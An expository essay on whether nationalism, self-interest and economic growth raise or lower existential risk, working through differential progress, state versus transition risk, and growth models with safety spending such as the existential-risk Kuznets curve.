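# Nationalism, Self-Interest and Economic Growth as Drivers of Existential Risk, and Whether Culture Can Slow Them

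## What counts as a non-intellectual driver of risk

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity, or an equally complete and permanent loss of its prospects. Existential risk is the probability of one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual form in *Existential Risks* (2002), which singled out dangers that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom excluded a world war fought with conventional weapons, and even a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from either.

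All-out nuclear war between the United States and Russia is the oldest remaining man-made existential risk. Bostrom included it because nobody could be sure that people would survive the effects on the climate, or that survivors would ever rebuild. He did not include a smaller nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan. Engineered disease is another existential risk. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally produced a strain of mousepox that killed every unprotected mouse and half of the vaccinated ones, and they published the work openly. Bostrom worried that somebody might deliberately do the same to a human virus. He also listed a superintelligent machine whose makers give it the wrong goals.

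A catalogue of this kind sorts risk by its immediate cause. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a second way of counting, borrowed from public health. Epidemiologists divide ill health among diseases, but they also ask how much of it would disappear if nobody smoked. Ord calls the equivalent of smoking an existential risk factor, and his main example is war between great powers. He put the total existential risk for this century at about one in six and guessed that removing great-power war might cut that total by as much as a tenth, which is more than a percentage point. These figures are judgements, not measurements, but they illustrate how a risk factor could matter more than several of the immediate causes in a catalogue that leaves it out.

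A driver of risk is a lasting social, political or economic development that raises or lowers existential risk. Some drivers are discoveries, but nationalism, self-interest and economic growth are not mainly discoveries, and the literature took some time to include them.

### From technologies to developments of any kind

Bostrom thought that if a feasible technology promises large profits, probably nobody can prevent its development, and that a single breach of a ban on something like self-replicating machines could be fatal. People can still influence how fast different technologies arrive and in what order. He therefore recommended "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biology, this means developing vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors first and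 delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon widened the idea in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). They pointed out that a good outcome from artificial intelligence would also depend on solving certain problems in decision theory and value theory, which are not technologies. They used the term "differential intellectual progress" for putting risk-reducing intellectual progress ahead of the risk-increasing kind. The essayist Brian Tomasik broadened the term further in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*. He wanted social science, cosmopolitan attitudes and institutions for cooperation to advance faster than technology as a whole, which he suspected did net harm, with many exceptions. Much of what he hoped for was a change in how people behave towards one another, which the word "intellectual" doesn't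 describe well.

Writing for Convergence Analysis in 2020, Michael Aird dropped the word "intellectual" and defined "differential progress" as putting risk-reducing developments of any kind ahead of risk-increasing ones. On this definition, technological development is a kind of intellectual progress, which is itself a kind of progress. "Progress" here means any lasting change, good or bad. One reader objected that slowing something harmful hardly counts as progress. Aird agreed that "development" would have been the better word, but he kept "progress" because it was already established and changing it could cause confusion.

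Aird listed nationalism (putting one's own nation's interests, standing or independence above those of other peoples), egoism (giving weight only, or almost only, to one's own interests) and economic growth as non-intellectual developments that might raise the risk. He listed democracy, cosmopolitanism (the view that people matter equally whatever their nation), pacifism, emotional stability, happiness and, again, economic growth as developments that might lower it. Growth is on both lists because writers dispute its effect more than that of the others. Aird said he did not know whether any of these developments actually has the effect in question. He was illustrating a concept, so later authors who cite the lists as findings are reading too much into them.

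The idea was not wholly new. Bostrom had already named peace, international cooperation and the traditions that help democracies prosper as "developments outside technology" that do good in almost every scenario. But he later broadened his use of "technology". *Differential progress*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, records that by 2019 he was applying the word to institutional designs, ideologies and memes as well as gadgets. In that broader sense, differential technological development covers nearly everything that Aird's term covers. The narrower sense is more convenient here because it distinguishes a technology, such as a new vaccine, from a cultural change, such as a new patriotic mood.

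Reducing risk is also different from doing good. Aird gives the example of bednets, which prevent infant deaths and are probably worth paying for whether or not they affect humanity's survival. Conversely, holding back a very slightly risky technology that would make billions of people better off would count as differential progress but could still be a mistake. The distinction matters most for growth, because even if growth raises existential risk a little, it doesn't follow that the world should have less growth.

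### Knowing about democracy and having it

The line between intellectual and non-intellectual developments is less clear than the definitions suggest. Aird tested it with democracy. Inventing democracy was an intellectual development, and so is teaching more people about it, which might help it spread. But in some countries the idea may already be widely known and not in use. Those countries need a political change, perhaps brought about by activists, rather than a further discovery.

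A commenter on the essay objected that applying an idea takes a good deal of intellectual work, and that the proposed division looked like the old one between fundamental and applied research, which blurs quickly. Aird partly agreed. A country that adopts democracy must decide how to draw its constituencies and whether to have a president or a parliamentary government, and answering those questions adds to human knowledge, if only locally. But he called these edge cases. Even if every such question were settled, someone would still have to do the work. The resulting shift in people's loyalties and values is influenced by knowledge but is not itself knowledge.

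The commenter pressed for a criterion, since people learn something in almost any interaction. Aird answered that a change is intellectual if somebody had to learn something for the outcome to occur. For example, a listener might come to support democracy because a speaker explained how it works. That change is intellectual because it depended on her new understanding. It would not be intellectual if the speaker merely made democracy look attractive and she warmed to it without reasoning about it. She would still have learned that the speaker is impressive, but her support would have come from her feelings rather than from that knowledge. The commenter agreed that this settled the difficulty.

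The distinction between intellectual and non-intellectual classifies actions but not the drivers themselves, because the same driver can be changed by either kind of means. A history textbook may strengthen nationalism through what it teaches, while a military parade may do so without teaching anyone anything. Aird allowed for this when he wrote that people could slow such developments by intellectual means, but perhaps also by making certain norms or ideologies less prominent, or by being less economically productive themselves. Calling nationalism a non-intellectual driver therefore means that it can grow or shrink without anyone learning anything new, though ideas can still affect it.

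### Adding up the risk

To compare drivers, one needs a measure of risk that runs over time. The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner supply a convenient one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, start from the hazard rate, written $\delta_t$, which is the probability of catastrophe per unit of time at date $t$, given survival so far. Cumulative risk, $X$, is the hazard rate added up over all future time, and the probability of surviving is $e$ to the minus that number:

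$$X=\int_0^\infty \delta_t\,dt, \qquad S=e^{-X}.$$

Cumulative risk is not a probability and can exceed one. For example, in the 2026 model of AI development in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a 75 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative risk of about 1.39, since the chance of avoiding catastrophe is $e^{-1.39}$, or about one quarter.

If the hazard rate stays at one in a thousand per year, cumulative risk reaches 0.1 after a century, and the chance of survival is about 90 percent. Cumulative risk reaches 1 after a thousand years, with a 37 percent chance of survival, and 10 after ten thousand years, with a chance of roughly one in 22,000. If the rate instead halves with each new century, the risk in the first hundred years is the same, but cumulative risk (0.1 plus 0.05 plus 0.025 and so on) never exceeds 0.2, and humanity has an 82 percent chance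 of lasting indefinitely.

Drivers can act on the height of the hazard rate or on its timing, and the same example shows how different the results may be. A driver that made every century a tenth more dangerous would raise the cumulative risk from 0.2 to 0.22 and cost less than two percentage points of survival. A driver that merely postponed the decline, so that the world endured one extra century at the original rate, would raise it to 0.3 and cost nearly eight. So it is not enough to ask whether growth or nationalism makes next year more dangerous. (Part of the danger may also come from the act of introducing new technologies and not from living with them, which complicates the sum.)

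Almost all of the hazard rate that matters here comes from human activity. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, Ord observed that *Homo sapiens* has lasted for about 2,000 centuries. If nature had imposed a risk of even 1 percent per century, the chance of surviving this long would have been about two in a billion. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the geological record and the survival of other mammals to put the natural hazard below one in 870,000 per year, a 2019 estimate that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite. No such record exists for the dangers that people create, which are the ones that social and political developments can affect.

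### Three routes to a higher or lower hazard rate

A driver can change which dangers people create. Economic growth pays for research, and Tomasik counts faster technology among its primary effects. Growth also affects which countries can afford the results. Tomasik notes that many African countries are probably too poor to pursue nuclear weapons, while somewhat richer countries such as India, Pakistan and Iran can do so. Hostility between nations can also influence what people develop, even when growth slows. A commenter Tomasik quotes expected a cold war between China and the United States to slow the economy while greatly speeding up research with military uses.

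A driver can also affect risk by changing how much effort a society puts into guarding against dangers it already faces. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a society gives up some consumption for safety, for example by banning a risky production method or paying for a system that detects pandemics, and a richer society is willing to give up more. Bostrom described the reduction of existential risk as a global public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods. A self-interested person or country that counts only its own share of the benefit will spend less than the world as a whole would want.

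The remaining route is through the likelihood that people will use dangerous things against each other, which can change without any new invention or any change in spending. In *The Precipice revisited*, Ord (2024) judged that the risk of nuclear war had risen since his book, because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race. The warheads had existed for decades, but relations between the states that own them had changed. Accidents partly belong on this route too, because, as Bostrom pointed out, rivals that keep large arsenals on hair-trigger alert run a significant risk of a war neither intended. Tomasik suggests that trade, by contrast, makes people more sympathetic to foreigners and war between their countries less likely.

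Growth acts on all three routes, but not obviously in the same direction. It may create new dangers as well as the money to guard against them, and it may calm some rivalries while arming new rivals. People can therefore largely agree on each mechanism and still disagree about whether growth raises or lowers risk overall. The models cover only part of this dispute. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model with safety policy, the hazard rate depends on the level of technology and the share of consumption given up for safety. There is no variable for hostility between countries, so a conclusion about growth from such a model holds only if growth improves international relations or leaves them roughly unchanged.

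### Advancing the good or slowing the bad

Differential progress can be pursued by speeding up risk-reducing developments or by slowing risk-increasing ones. Aird made a "quick, tentative claim" that the first may often be better than shutting things down, removing funds or restricting knowledge. He reasoned that people generally like technology, funding and access to knowledge, so attempts to limit them are likely to meet more resistance than support for something beneficial would. He added that bans on lines of research seem to have a patchy record, and that advancing something good tends to have welcome side effects, whereas holding something back may have unwelcome ones. He said these claims needed more evidence than he could give.

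There is at least anecdotal support for this in the case of research. The introductory essay *Differential technological development* quotes a scene from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which a policymaker proposes to cut funding for a worrying field and scientists respond with "a howl of opposition". They tell her that the cut is futile because somebody else will do the work anyway. Bostrom remarks that almost nobody raises this objection when a government proposes to increase a field's funding, though it would apply just as well. He suspects self-serving bias, but he also sees a national motive, since a country may as well have the benefit of being first if the harm will come regardless.

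It is less clear how far the claim applies to nationalism, egoism and growth. Aird called his examples of slowing harmful developments especially uncertain because they might meet resistance. Even without the evidence on backlash against bans and censorship, the comparison has problems. Promoting cosmopolitanism is meant to be gentler than suppressing nationalism, but a convinced nationalist may see little difference. Growth is on both lists and cannot be assigned to one until its effect on the risk is known.

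## Does faster growth shorten or lengthen exposure to danger?

Whether faster growth shortens or lengthens exposure to danger depends on how the danger arises, even in the simple case where all technologies speed up or slow down together and nobody changes safety policy in response. Neither assumption is realistic, since growth may favour dangerous research over protective research, and richer societies may spend more on safety.

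State risk lasts as long as a dangerous technology or situation exists. Transition risk comes from developing or introducing a new technology. The Effective Altruism Forum's *State vs. step risk* traces the distinction to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and illustrates state risk with asteroids. If nobody learns to deflect them, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is one more year in which it could hit. Transition risk doesn't generally depend on time like this. If introducing some technology carries a 1 percent chance of disaster, waiting longer to introduce it does not by itself change that chance.

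### Getting through dangerous stages sooner

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with state risk alone. They let the hazard rate depend only on the level of technology, $A$, which includes both protective and dangerous technologies. At some level, for instance, many people may be able to engineer pathogens while governments can detect new diseases and produce vaccines. The hazard rate can rise or fall as technology advances, but it never reaches zero.

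Technology in this model always advances and passes each level exactly once, so the sum that gives cumulative risk can run over technology levels instead of time. The time that the world spends in a small range of levels, $dA$, is the size of that range divided by the speed of progress there, $\dot A_A$. This gives

$$X=\int_0^\infty \delta(A_t)\,dt=\int_{A_0}^{\infty}\frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A_A}\,dA.$$

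Each level's contribution to the total hazard is its hazard rate multiplied by the time spent there. Faster progress shortens that time without changing any level's hazard rate, so it cannot raise the total.

A century with a risk of 0.1 percent a year has a cumulative risk of 0.1, which leaves a 90.5 percent chance of survival. If the world gets through the same stages of technology in 50 years, the cumulative risk is 0.05 and the chance of survival is about 95.1 percent. What follows is the same in both cases, except that the faster world reaches it 50 years earlier.

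The result also holds when later stages are more dangerous. Suppose the risk is 0.1 percent a year in the first half of the stages and 0.2 percent a year in the second half. A slow world spends 50 years on each half, and its annual risks add up to 0.15. A fast world spends 25 years on each, and its risks add up to 0.075. People living through year 50 might still think faster growth was more dangerous, because the slow world has accumulated only 0.05 by then, but it has yet to go through its more dangerous half.

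A temporary boom is different from an acceleration in this sense. If technology jumps ahead for ten years and then falls back to its old path, the world spends those ten years at a different hazard rate without getting through any dangerous period sooner. It is worse off if that rate is higher.

The argument does not show that the world will ever become safe. Humanity can last indefinitely only if the hazard rate falls towards zero quickly enough for cumulative risk to be finite. If the hazard rate instead settles at a constant level above zero as technology advances, catastrophe is eventually certain, with or without a temporary acceleration. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that, on this model alone, anyone who thinks technology has made the world more dangerous so far would be accelerating technology in "blind hope" that the trend will reverse.

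A permanent acceleration can sometimes make survival possible. For example, if the hazard rate is inversely proportional to the level of technology and technology advances by the same amount every year, the hazard rate falls so slowly that cumulative risk grows without limit. Advancing by the same percentage every year instead makes the hazard rate fall exponentially, which keeps cumulative risk finite.

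Permanent stagnation would keep the hazard rate at its present level for ever, so catastrophe would become certain even if continued progress would have led to safety. Going back to an earlier, safer level of technology wouldn't help for long. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that if a disaster returned the world to the technology of 1924, people would mostly have to live through the past century's nuclear standoffs, dirty industrialisation and biological hazards again. After enough repetitions, one of them would presumably end in catastrophe.

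The certainty of catastrophe applies only over unlimited time, so growth can still affect how long humanity lasts. Suppose today's technology carries a 0.1 percent annual risk of catastrophe and every later level carries 1 percent. Catastrophe is eventually certain with or without growth, but the expected wait is 1,000 years in a stagnant world and about a century once the world has advanced. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's first draft, a commenter asked whether the expected number of lives should count as well as the chance of surviving indefinitely. Aschenbrenner replied that worlds in which humanity survives for a very long time are dramatically more valuable than worlds where catastrophe is inevitable, but he agreed that the second kind deserved more thought.

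### Risks that people take once

Bostrom's 2019 urn analogy describes transition risk. Each invention is a ball that humanity draws from an urn and cannot put back. Most balls so far have been beneficial or mixed, but the urn may contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Drawing faster would bring out any black ball sooner but would not change what is in the urn.

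Suppose people will run ten experiments, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of surviving all ten is $0.99^{10}$, or 90.4 percent, whether they take a decade or a single year. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* compared the problem to walking or running a fixed distance in the rain. A runner spends less time getting wet in ordinary rain, but if the raindrops hung motionless in the air, the runner would hit the same drops as the walker.

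Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for cases in between with a parameter, $\zeta$ (zeta), which measures how strongly the hazard rate responds to the speed of progress. Without safety policy, their hazard rate is

$$\delta_t=\bar\delta A_t^{\alpha}\dot A_t^{\zeta},$$

where $\bar\delta$ is a constant and $\alpha$ describes how the danger changes at more advanced levels. Dividing by speed, as before, gives the cumulative risk:

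$$X=\int_{A_0}^{\infty}\bar\delta A^{\alpha}\dot A_A^{\zeta-1}\,dA.$$

Doubling the speed multiplies the hazard rate by $2^{\zeta}$ and halves the time, so it multiplies cumulative risk by $2^{\zeta-1}$. For a series of experiments with a cumulative risk of 0.1 at the original speed, doubling the speed has these effects:

| Zeta | Hazard rate at double speed | Time taken | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
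| 0 | unchanged | half | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as high | half | 0.07 |
| 1 | twice as high | half | 0.10 |
| 2 | four times as high | half | 0.20 |

Acceleration therefore lowers risk if zeta is below 1, makes no difference if it equals 1, and raises risk if it is above 1. Alpha does not affect whether acceleration raises or lowers risk. When zeta is zero, the formula describes pure state risk. The economist Charles Jones's "Russian roulette" model of innovation implicitly sets zeta at 1. In that model, it can be best to stop at some level of technology, but how fast people get there does not affect the risk.

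Nobody has measured zeta. It might well exceed 1 if people in a hurry start the next experiment before learning from the last, or if several accidents at once overwhelm the people who would have contained them one at a time.

Under pure transition risk, a permanent halt is the safest choice, even where faster progress is safer than slower progress. In the example of ten experiments with zeta at 0.5, the cumulative risk is 0.1 at one experiment a year. At a hundredth of that speed, the hazard rate is a tenth of what it was, but the series takes 1,000 years instead of ten, so cumulative risk rises to 1 and the chance of survival falls to 37 percent. Going slower still would raise the risk further. People eventually run all ten experiments at any positive speed, but if they stopped for good before the first one, the risk would be zero. A temporary pause wouldn't remove the risk, since the same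 experiments would still be ahead.

### A safest speed

The world probably faces both state risk and transition risk. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner object that earlier studies treated stagnation as perfectly safe, although risky technologies already exist. They conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk "is typically positive and may easily be high". This conclusion also counts the safety that wealth can buy, but part of their argument depends only on state and transition risk. 2PM, a business publication, quotes the relevant passage in *Strategy* (2026). If the hazard rate rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth lowers state risk and raises transition risk. The safest growth rate can then be finite, but it is above zero as long as any state risk remains.

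An invented example shows how this works. Let a speed of 1 stand for today's rate of progress, and suppose that existing technology carries a hazard of 0.1 percent a year. Suppose also that new experiments add 0.025 percent a year at today's speed, and that this part rises with the square of speed. The risk from completing what is now a year's worth of progress, at speed $v$, is

$$\frac{0.1}{v}+0.025\,v \quad\text{percent}.$$

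The total risk is 0.125 percent at today's speed, falls to 0.1 percent at double speed, and returns to 0.125 percent at four times the speed. At half speed it is about 0.21 percent, and it grows without limit as progress approaches a standstill. In this example the safest speed is twice today's, but if the state risk were a hundred times smaller, it would be a fifth of today's.

So the safest rate can be positive without the present rate being too slow. 2PM infers that slowing technological progress usually makes the collapse of civilisation more likely, but this follows only if the world is now below the safest rate. Ord (2024), in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, makes a similar point about the claim that societies are most stable when their economies grow by 3 to 5 percent a year. Even if true, this claim supports faster growth in an economy growing at 2 percent, but perhaps not in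 one growing at 5 percent.

Recent models of AI development apply the same accounting to a much shorter period. In the baseline of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent, with equal contributions from state and transition risk. If developers took twice as long at every level of capability and learned nothing about safety in the extra time, state risk would double while transition risk stayed the same, raising the chance of catastrophe to about 87 percent. If they took half as long, it would fall to about 65 percent.

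Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models several ways of slowing AI development in the case where safety research achieves nothing. The model covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, which lasts 18 months at full speed. A limit on the share of computing power used to improve AI stretches this period to 30 months and raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A 12-month pause at the start lowers it by 4.7 points, because the early systems are not very dangerous to live with and computing power keeps growing during the pause, so developers later pass through the dangerous levels faster. The same pause raises the risk if it starts after about month 13.

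Gan's early pause helps only because transition risk in the model is proportional to speed. If risk rose more steeply with speed, the rapid catching-up could cancel the benefit. The figures rest on forecasters' judgements. People who want to slow AI down generally expect safety research to make progress in the meantime. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level to about 36 percent of what it would have been.

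### Would a halted world be dangerous?

Many people find the result about stagnation hard to believe because they think the worst technologies do not exist yet. In the 2019 discussion, a commenter, riceissa, imagined growth stopping for 1,000 years. In Aschenbrenner's model, the hazard rate would stay constant throughout, but riceissa expected it to drop close to zero because nobody would be inventing anything dangerous. Ord's estimates for individual man-made dangers add up to a risk of about 19 percent this century. Riceissa thought 0.3 to 4 percent would remain without superintelligent machines and unforeseen technologies, and with a smaller risk from engineered diseases.

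One reply in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* was that even a risk of 1 percent a century leads to extinction after enough centuries. Another was that the comparison is questionable because Ord's figure is not today's hazard rate. It covers the whole century and consists mostly of dangers that he expects later in it. If today's rate is 1 percent a century, the paper's guess is that most of it comes from existing conditions such as nuclear stockpiles and climate instability, so stopping growth might reduce it only to 0.8 percent.

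The reply compares a halt with the present, while riceissa compares it with the century that would otherwise follow, so the two sides are closer than they appear. A 19 percent chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative risk of 0.21. A halted world would take about 21 centuries to accumulate that much risk at 1 percent a century, 5 at 4 percent, and 70 at 0.3 percent. On these figures, a halt is much safer for a long time. Continued progress is safer in the end only if the hazard rate becomes very low after the dangerous period, and there is no reason to expect this in the model without safety policy.

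The timing of the halt matters too. The same commenter would be more worried if growth stopped just after the invention of a dangerous technology that contributes little to growth. Another reply suggested that people who imagine a safe, stagnant world may be assuming that work on safety continues, for example on clean energy or on relations between the United States and China. The hazard rate could then fall, but this would violate the simple model's requirement that consumption and protection move together.

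### Whether an early start lasts

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that, apart from any effect on survival, faster growth makes little difference to the distant future. Each generation can pass on a richer world to the next, but not indefinitely. Growth at 2 percent a year would multiply output by about $10^{86}$ in ten thousand years, far more than the number of atoms in the galaxy. Material progress must therefore slow to almost nothing long before humanity ends. Christiano expects distant descendants to live in a "saturated" world, whether their ancestors grew rich early or late.

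Christiano thinks that most threats to humanity's long-term future come from human activity, so progress brings the problems forward almost as fast as the ability to solve them. If somebody had replaced the world of 1800 with the world of 1900, the nineteenth century would have been much more pleasant, but the same events would then have followed a hundred years early. Christiano accepts that growth is good for people alive now, and would probably treat it as an overwhelming priority if only the next few generations counted.

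A critic replied that the timing of some threats, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and contact with extraterrestrials, doesn't depend on human progress, and that a more advanced civilisation would be better prepared for them. Christiano put the combined chance of such events below 0.01 percent a year. The critic noted that this could add up to 10 percent over a thousand years. But reaching full protection one year earlier removes only one year of exposure, which reduces the risk by at most about 0.01 percent.

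Marginal Revolution's *Eternal economic growth and Effective Altruism* (2022) rejects the argument from physical limits, partly because growth may involve dematerialisation, in which people get more value from less material. This weakens calculations based on counting atoms, but it does not show that value can grow without limit. Christiano's conclusion requires only that growth eventually becomes very slow.

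According to Christiano's argument, a general acceleration hardly matters to the far future, but Ord shows that it could be harmful. He imagines a burst of progress that leaves civilisation permanently one year ahead in science, wealth, moral norms and everything else. If humanity's end has a fixed date, for instance because the sun burns out, people lose a year at today's quality of life and gain one at the final quality, which may be much higher. But if the end comes at a certain stage of development, perhaps because of a weapon that anyone can build, it comes a year early, and humanity loses a year without gaining one. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better.

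Ord does not say which kind of ending is more likely. He notes that if the final years are ten times as good as the present ones, acceleration breaks even when there is a 10 percent chance that the end date is fixed. It would gain the equivalent of nine present years if the date is fixed and lose one if it is not. He complains that advocates of progress rarely consider the question, which he says cannot be settled by historical evidence that lives have improved.

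An end that comes at a certain stage is a transition risk. The answer is different for state risk, as Ord acknowledges in a note. If the whole pattern of hazard rates moves a year earlier, people lose a year of life at today's quality but also avoid a year of today's danger. At a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, and assuming a surviving humanity has a million years ahead, avoiding that danger is worth about 1,000 expected years. Ord also distinguishes speeding up progress from having any progress at all. Progress may be better than stasis, and worth protecting if it is fragile, even if humanity eventually brings about its own end.

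## Do richer societies buy more safety?

In the simple models, safety policy stays the same while technology advances. But people may choose to spend more on staying alive as they grow richer. If they spend enough, the hazard rate could rise with technology for a time and then fall, and faster growth would bring the fall sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution rises and then falls as a country develops. This pattern would give people who favour faster growth a reason to expect a safer period after the dangerous one.

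### Why survival becomes more valuable

As people get richer, a little extra consumption matters much less to them, but they lose at least as much by dying. They therefore become willing to give up more consumption for the same cut in the risk of death. Economists call this a wealth effect, and they can observe it in the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people pay for small cuts in their risk of death, scaled up to one life. If each of 10,000 people would pay $500 to remove a one-in-10,000 risk of dying, the value of a statistical life is $5 million.

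The strength of the effect depends on gamma ($\gamma$), the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a standard formula for the utility of a year of life at consumption level $C$:

$$u(C)=\frac{C^{1-\gamma}-1}{1-\gamma}.$$

A consumption level of 1 makes life only just worth living. With gamma at 1.5, the formula gives these values:

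| Consumption | Utility of a year | Value of a little more consumption, per unit | Value of a year of life, in years of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.125 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.33 | 0.037 | 4 |
| 16 | 1.50 | 0.016 | 6 |
| 100 | 1.80 | 0.001 | 18 |

Between the first row and the last, consumption rises 25-fold, but the value of a year of life, measured in consumption, rises 225-fold. Utility less than doubles, and it can never exceed 2. If gamma were 0.5 instead, utility could grow without limit, but a year of life would never be worth more than two years of consumption.

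The economist Nancy Stokey applied diminishing returns of this kind to pollution in 1998. In her model, environmental damage grows with the economy until cleaning up is worth the cost, and then falls sharply. But pollution only makes life somewhat worse, while an existential catastrophe ends it. *Life and Growth* (Jones 2016) added the value of life itself. Some new technologies save lives and others threaten them, and Jones found that a society with standard preferences may come to value safety over growth. Its best growth rate may then be well below what it could achieve. Jones's "Russian roulette" model covers existential risk, but he also read it as describing inventions such as asbestos or lead paint, which kill a small part of the population.

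Aschenbrenner's first draft, from 2019, applied both ideas to existential risk. Its economy has one sector for consumption goods and another for safety goods, which include laboratory protection, better locks on nuclear weapons and even non-proliferation treaties. The hazard rate depends on the total output of each, $C$ and $H$:

$$\delta_t=\bar\delta\,C_t^{\epsilon}H_t^{-\beta}.$$

If both sectors double in size, the hazard rate changes by a factor of $2^{\epsilon-\beta}$. When $\beta$ is larger than $\epsilon$, growth makes the world safer even if safety's share of the economy never changes. When $\epsilon$ is somewhat larger, the hazard rate keeps rising if that share stays constant, but society can still bring it down by moving workers and scientists into safety. When $\epsilon$ is much larger and research yields rapidly diminishing returns, it may be impossible to avert a catastrophe.

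### Choosing how much risk to run

The 2024 version of the paper has a simpler model. Technology, $A$, sets the highest level of consumption that society could reach, and it grows at a constant rate, $g$. A planner who decides for the whole world chooses the share of this potential, $x$, that people actually consume. They give up the rest for safety. Consumption and the hazard rate are then

$$C_t=A_tx_t,\qquad \delta_t=\bar\delta A_t^{\alpha}x_t^{\beta}.$$

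Alpha is positive, so better technology makes the world more dangerous if $x$ stays the same. Beta is larger than 1, so each further sacrifice adds less safety than the one before. Beta is also larger than alpha, so society can use better technology to become safer without becoming poorer. Suppose alpha is 1 and beta is 2, and technology doubles. If people consume everything they can, the hazard rate doubles too. If they keep their old standard of living, $x$ halves, and so does the hazard rate.

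The planner discounts future utility and need not care much about the distant future. Suppose she lets people consume 1 percent more. They gain utility in proportion to $C^{1-\gamma}$, but the hazard rate rises by about beta percent, which puts at risk the discounted value of civilisation's whole future, $v$. At the best interior choice of $x$, the gain and the loss are equal:

$$C_t^{1-\gamma}=\beta\,\delta_t v_t.$$

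In a poor society, consumption is so valuable that the gain exceeds the loss even when $x$ is 1. The planner therefore gives up nothing, and the hazard rate rises with technology. As society grows richer, the gain from consumption shrinks, while the hazard rate and the value of the future both rise. At some level of technology the two sides become equal, and beyond it the planner starts to reduce $x$:

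$$x_t=\left(\bar\delta\beta A_t^{\alpha+\gamma-1}v_t\right)^{-\frac{1}{\beta+\gamma-1}}.$$

Consumption continues to grow after this point, but more slowly than technology would allow.

Whether humanity can last indefinitely depends on gamma. Once the planner has begun to buy safety, the hazard rate equals $C^{1-\gamma}/(\beta v)$. If gamma is above 1, the numerator shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, while the value of the future stays bounded because utility has a ceiling. The hazard rate eventually falls exponentially, and cumulative risk is finite. If gamma is below 1, the numerator and the value of the future eventually grow at the same rate, so the hazard rate becomes constant and catastrophe is eventually certain. If gamma is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to $1/t$, too slowly to keep cumulative risk finite.

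So a society of impatient people can make itself safe without caring about remote generations, provided that extra consumption loses its value quickly enough as people grow richer. They will eventually have few better uses for additional wealth than protecting the lives they already enjoy.

### What the simulation shows

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the curve with a growth rate and a discount rate of 2 percent a year and a gamma of 1.5, all central estimates from macroeconomics. They set alpha to 1, beta to 2, the starting level of technology to 2 and the constant $\bar\delta$ to 0.00012. If the first year stands for 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers became possible, year 75 is roughly the present. By then, a year of life in the model is worth about four years of consumption, close to an estimate of five for the United States in 2019.

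In the model, the hazard rate is about 0.1 percent a year today and peaks at nearly 0.2 percent in about 25 years. The probability of surviving from today onwards is about 65 percent. The authors chose alpha, beta and $\bar\delta$ to match a well-known figure of 0.1 percent from the economist Nicholas Stern and to make the hazard rate turn down at about year 100, so these figures are not forecasts.

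Most of the danger comes after the peak. A survival chance of 65 percent corresponds to a cumulative risk of 0.43, and the 25 years before the peak contribute only about 0.035 of that. The hazard rate then declines slowly, eventually by just 0.4 percent a year, which halves it roughly every 170 years. Even this decline requires people to give up most of the consumption they could have. By year 300, technology could support about 90 times today's consumption, but the planner would allow only about 8 percent of that. People would still consume seven or eight times as much as they do now.

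If technology suddenly jumps ten years ahead, multiplying its level by about 1.22, the world skips a decade in which the hazard rate is slightly above 0.1 percent a year. This cuts cumulative risk by about 0.011 and raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. The planner gives up nothing for safety during those ten years with or without the jump, so the gain comes entirely from skipping them. Survival is still possible only with policy, because without it the hazard rate in this model would rise forever.

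A longer period of faster growth also helps because people who expect a richer future have more to lose and should start buying safety earlier. According to Trammell and Aschenbrenner, a permanent improvement in technology affects policy about as much as a proportional fall in the discount rate. Making people richer can therefore partly substitute for persuading them to care more about the future.

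Growth must continue for a long time, though. If technology grew only as a power of time, $t^k$, then under the simulation's parameters humanity would have a chance of lasting indefinitely only if $k$ exceeded 5. If technology stopped at 1,000 times today's level, the hazard rate would remain at about 0.04 percent a year, and catastrophe would come after about 2,400 years on average. This matters if Christiano is right that growth must eventually slow to almost nothing, although a much higher plateau would be much safer.

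Policy also strengthens the case for acceleration when the danger comes from introducing new technologies. Once society has begun to buy safety, a brief acceleration lowers risk if zeta is below $1+\beta/(\gamma-1)$, which is 5 with the simulation's beta and gamma, rather than only if zeta is below 1. This result depends partly on safety measures that cover many experiments at once, such as monitoring wastewater for new diseases, rather than equipment that each laboratory must buy separately.

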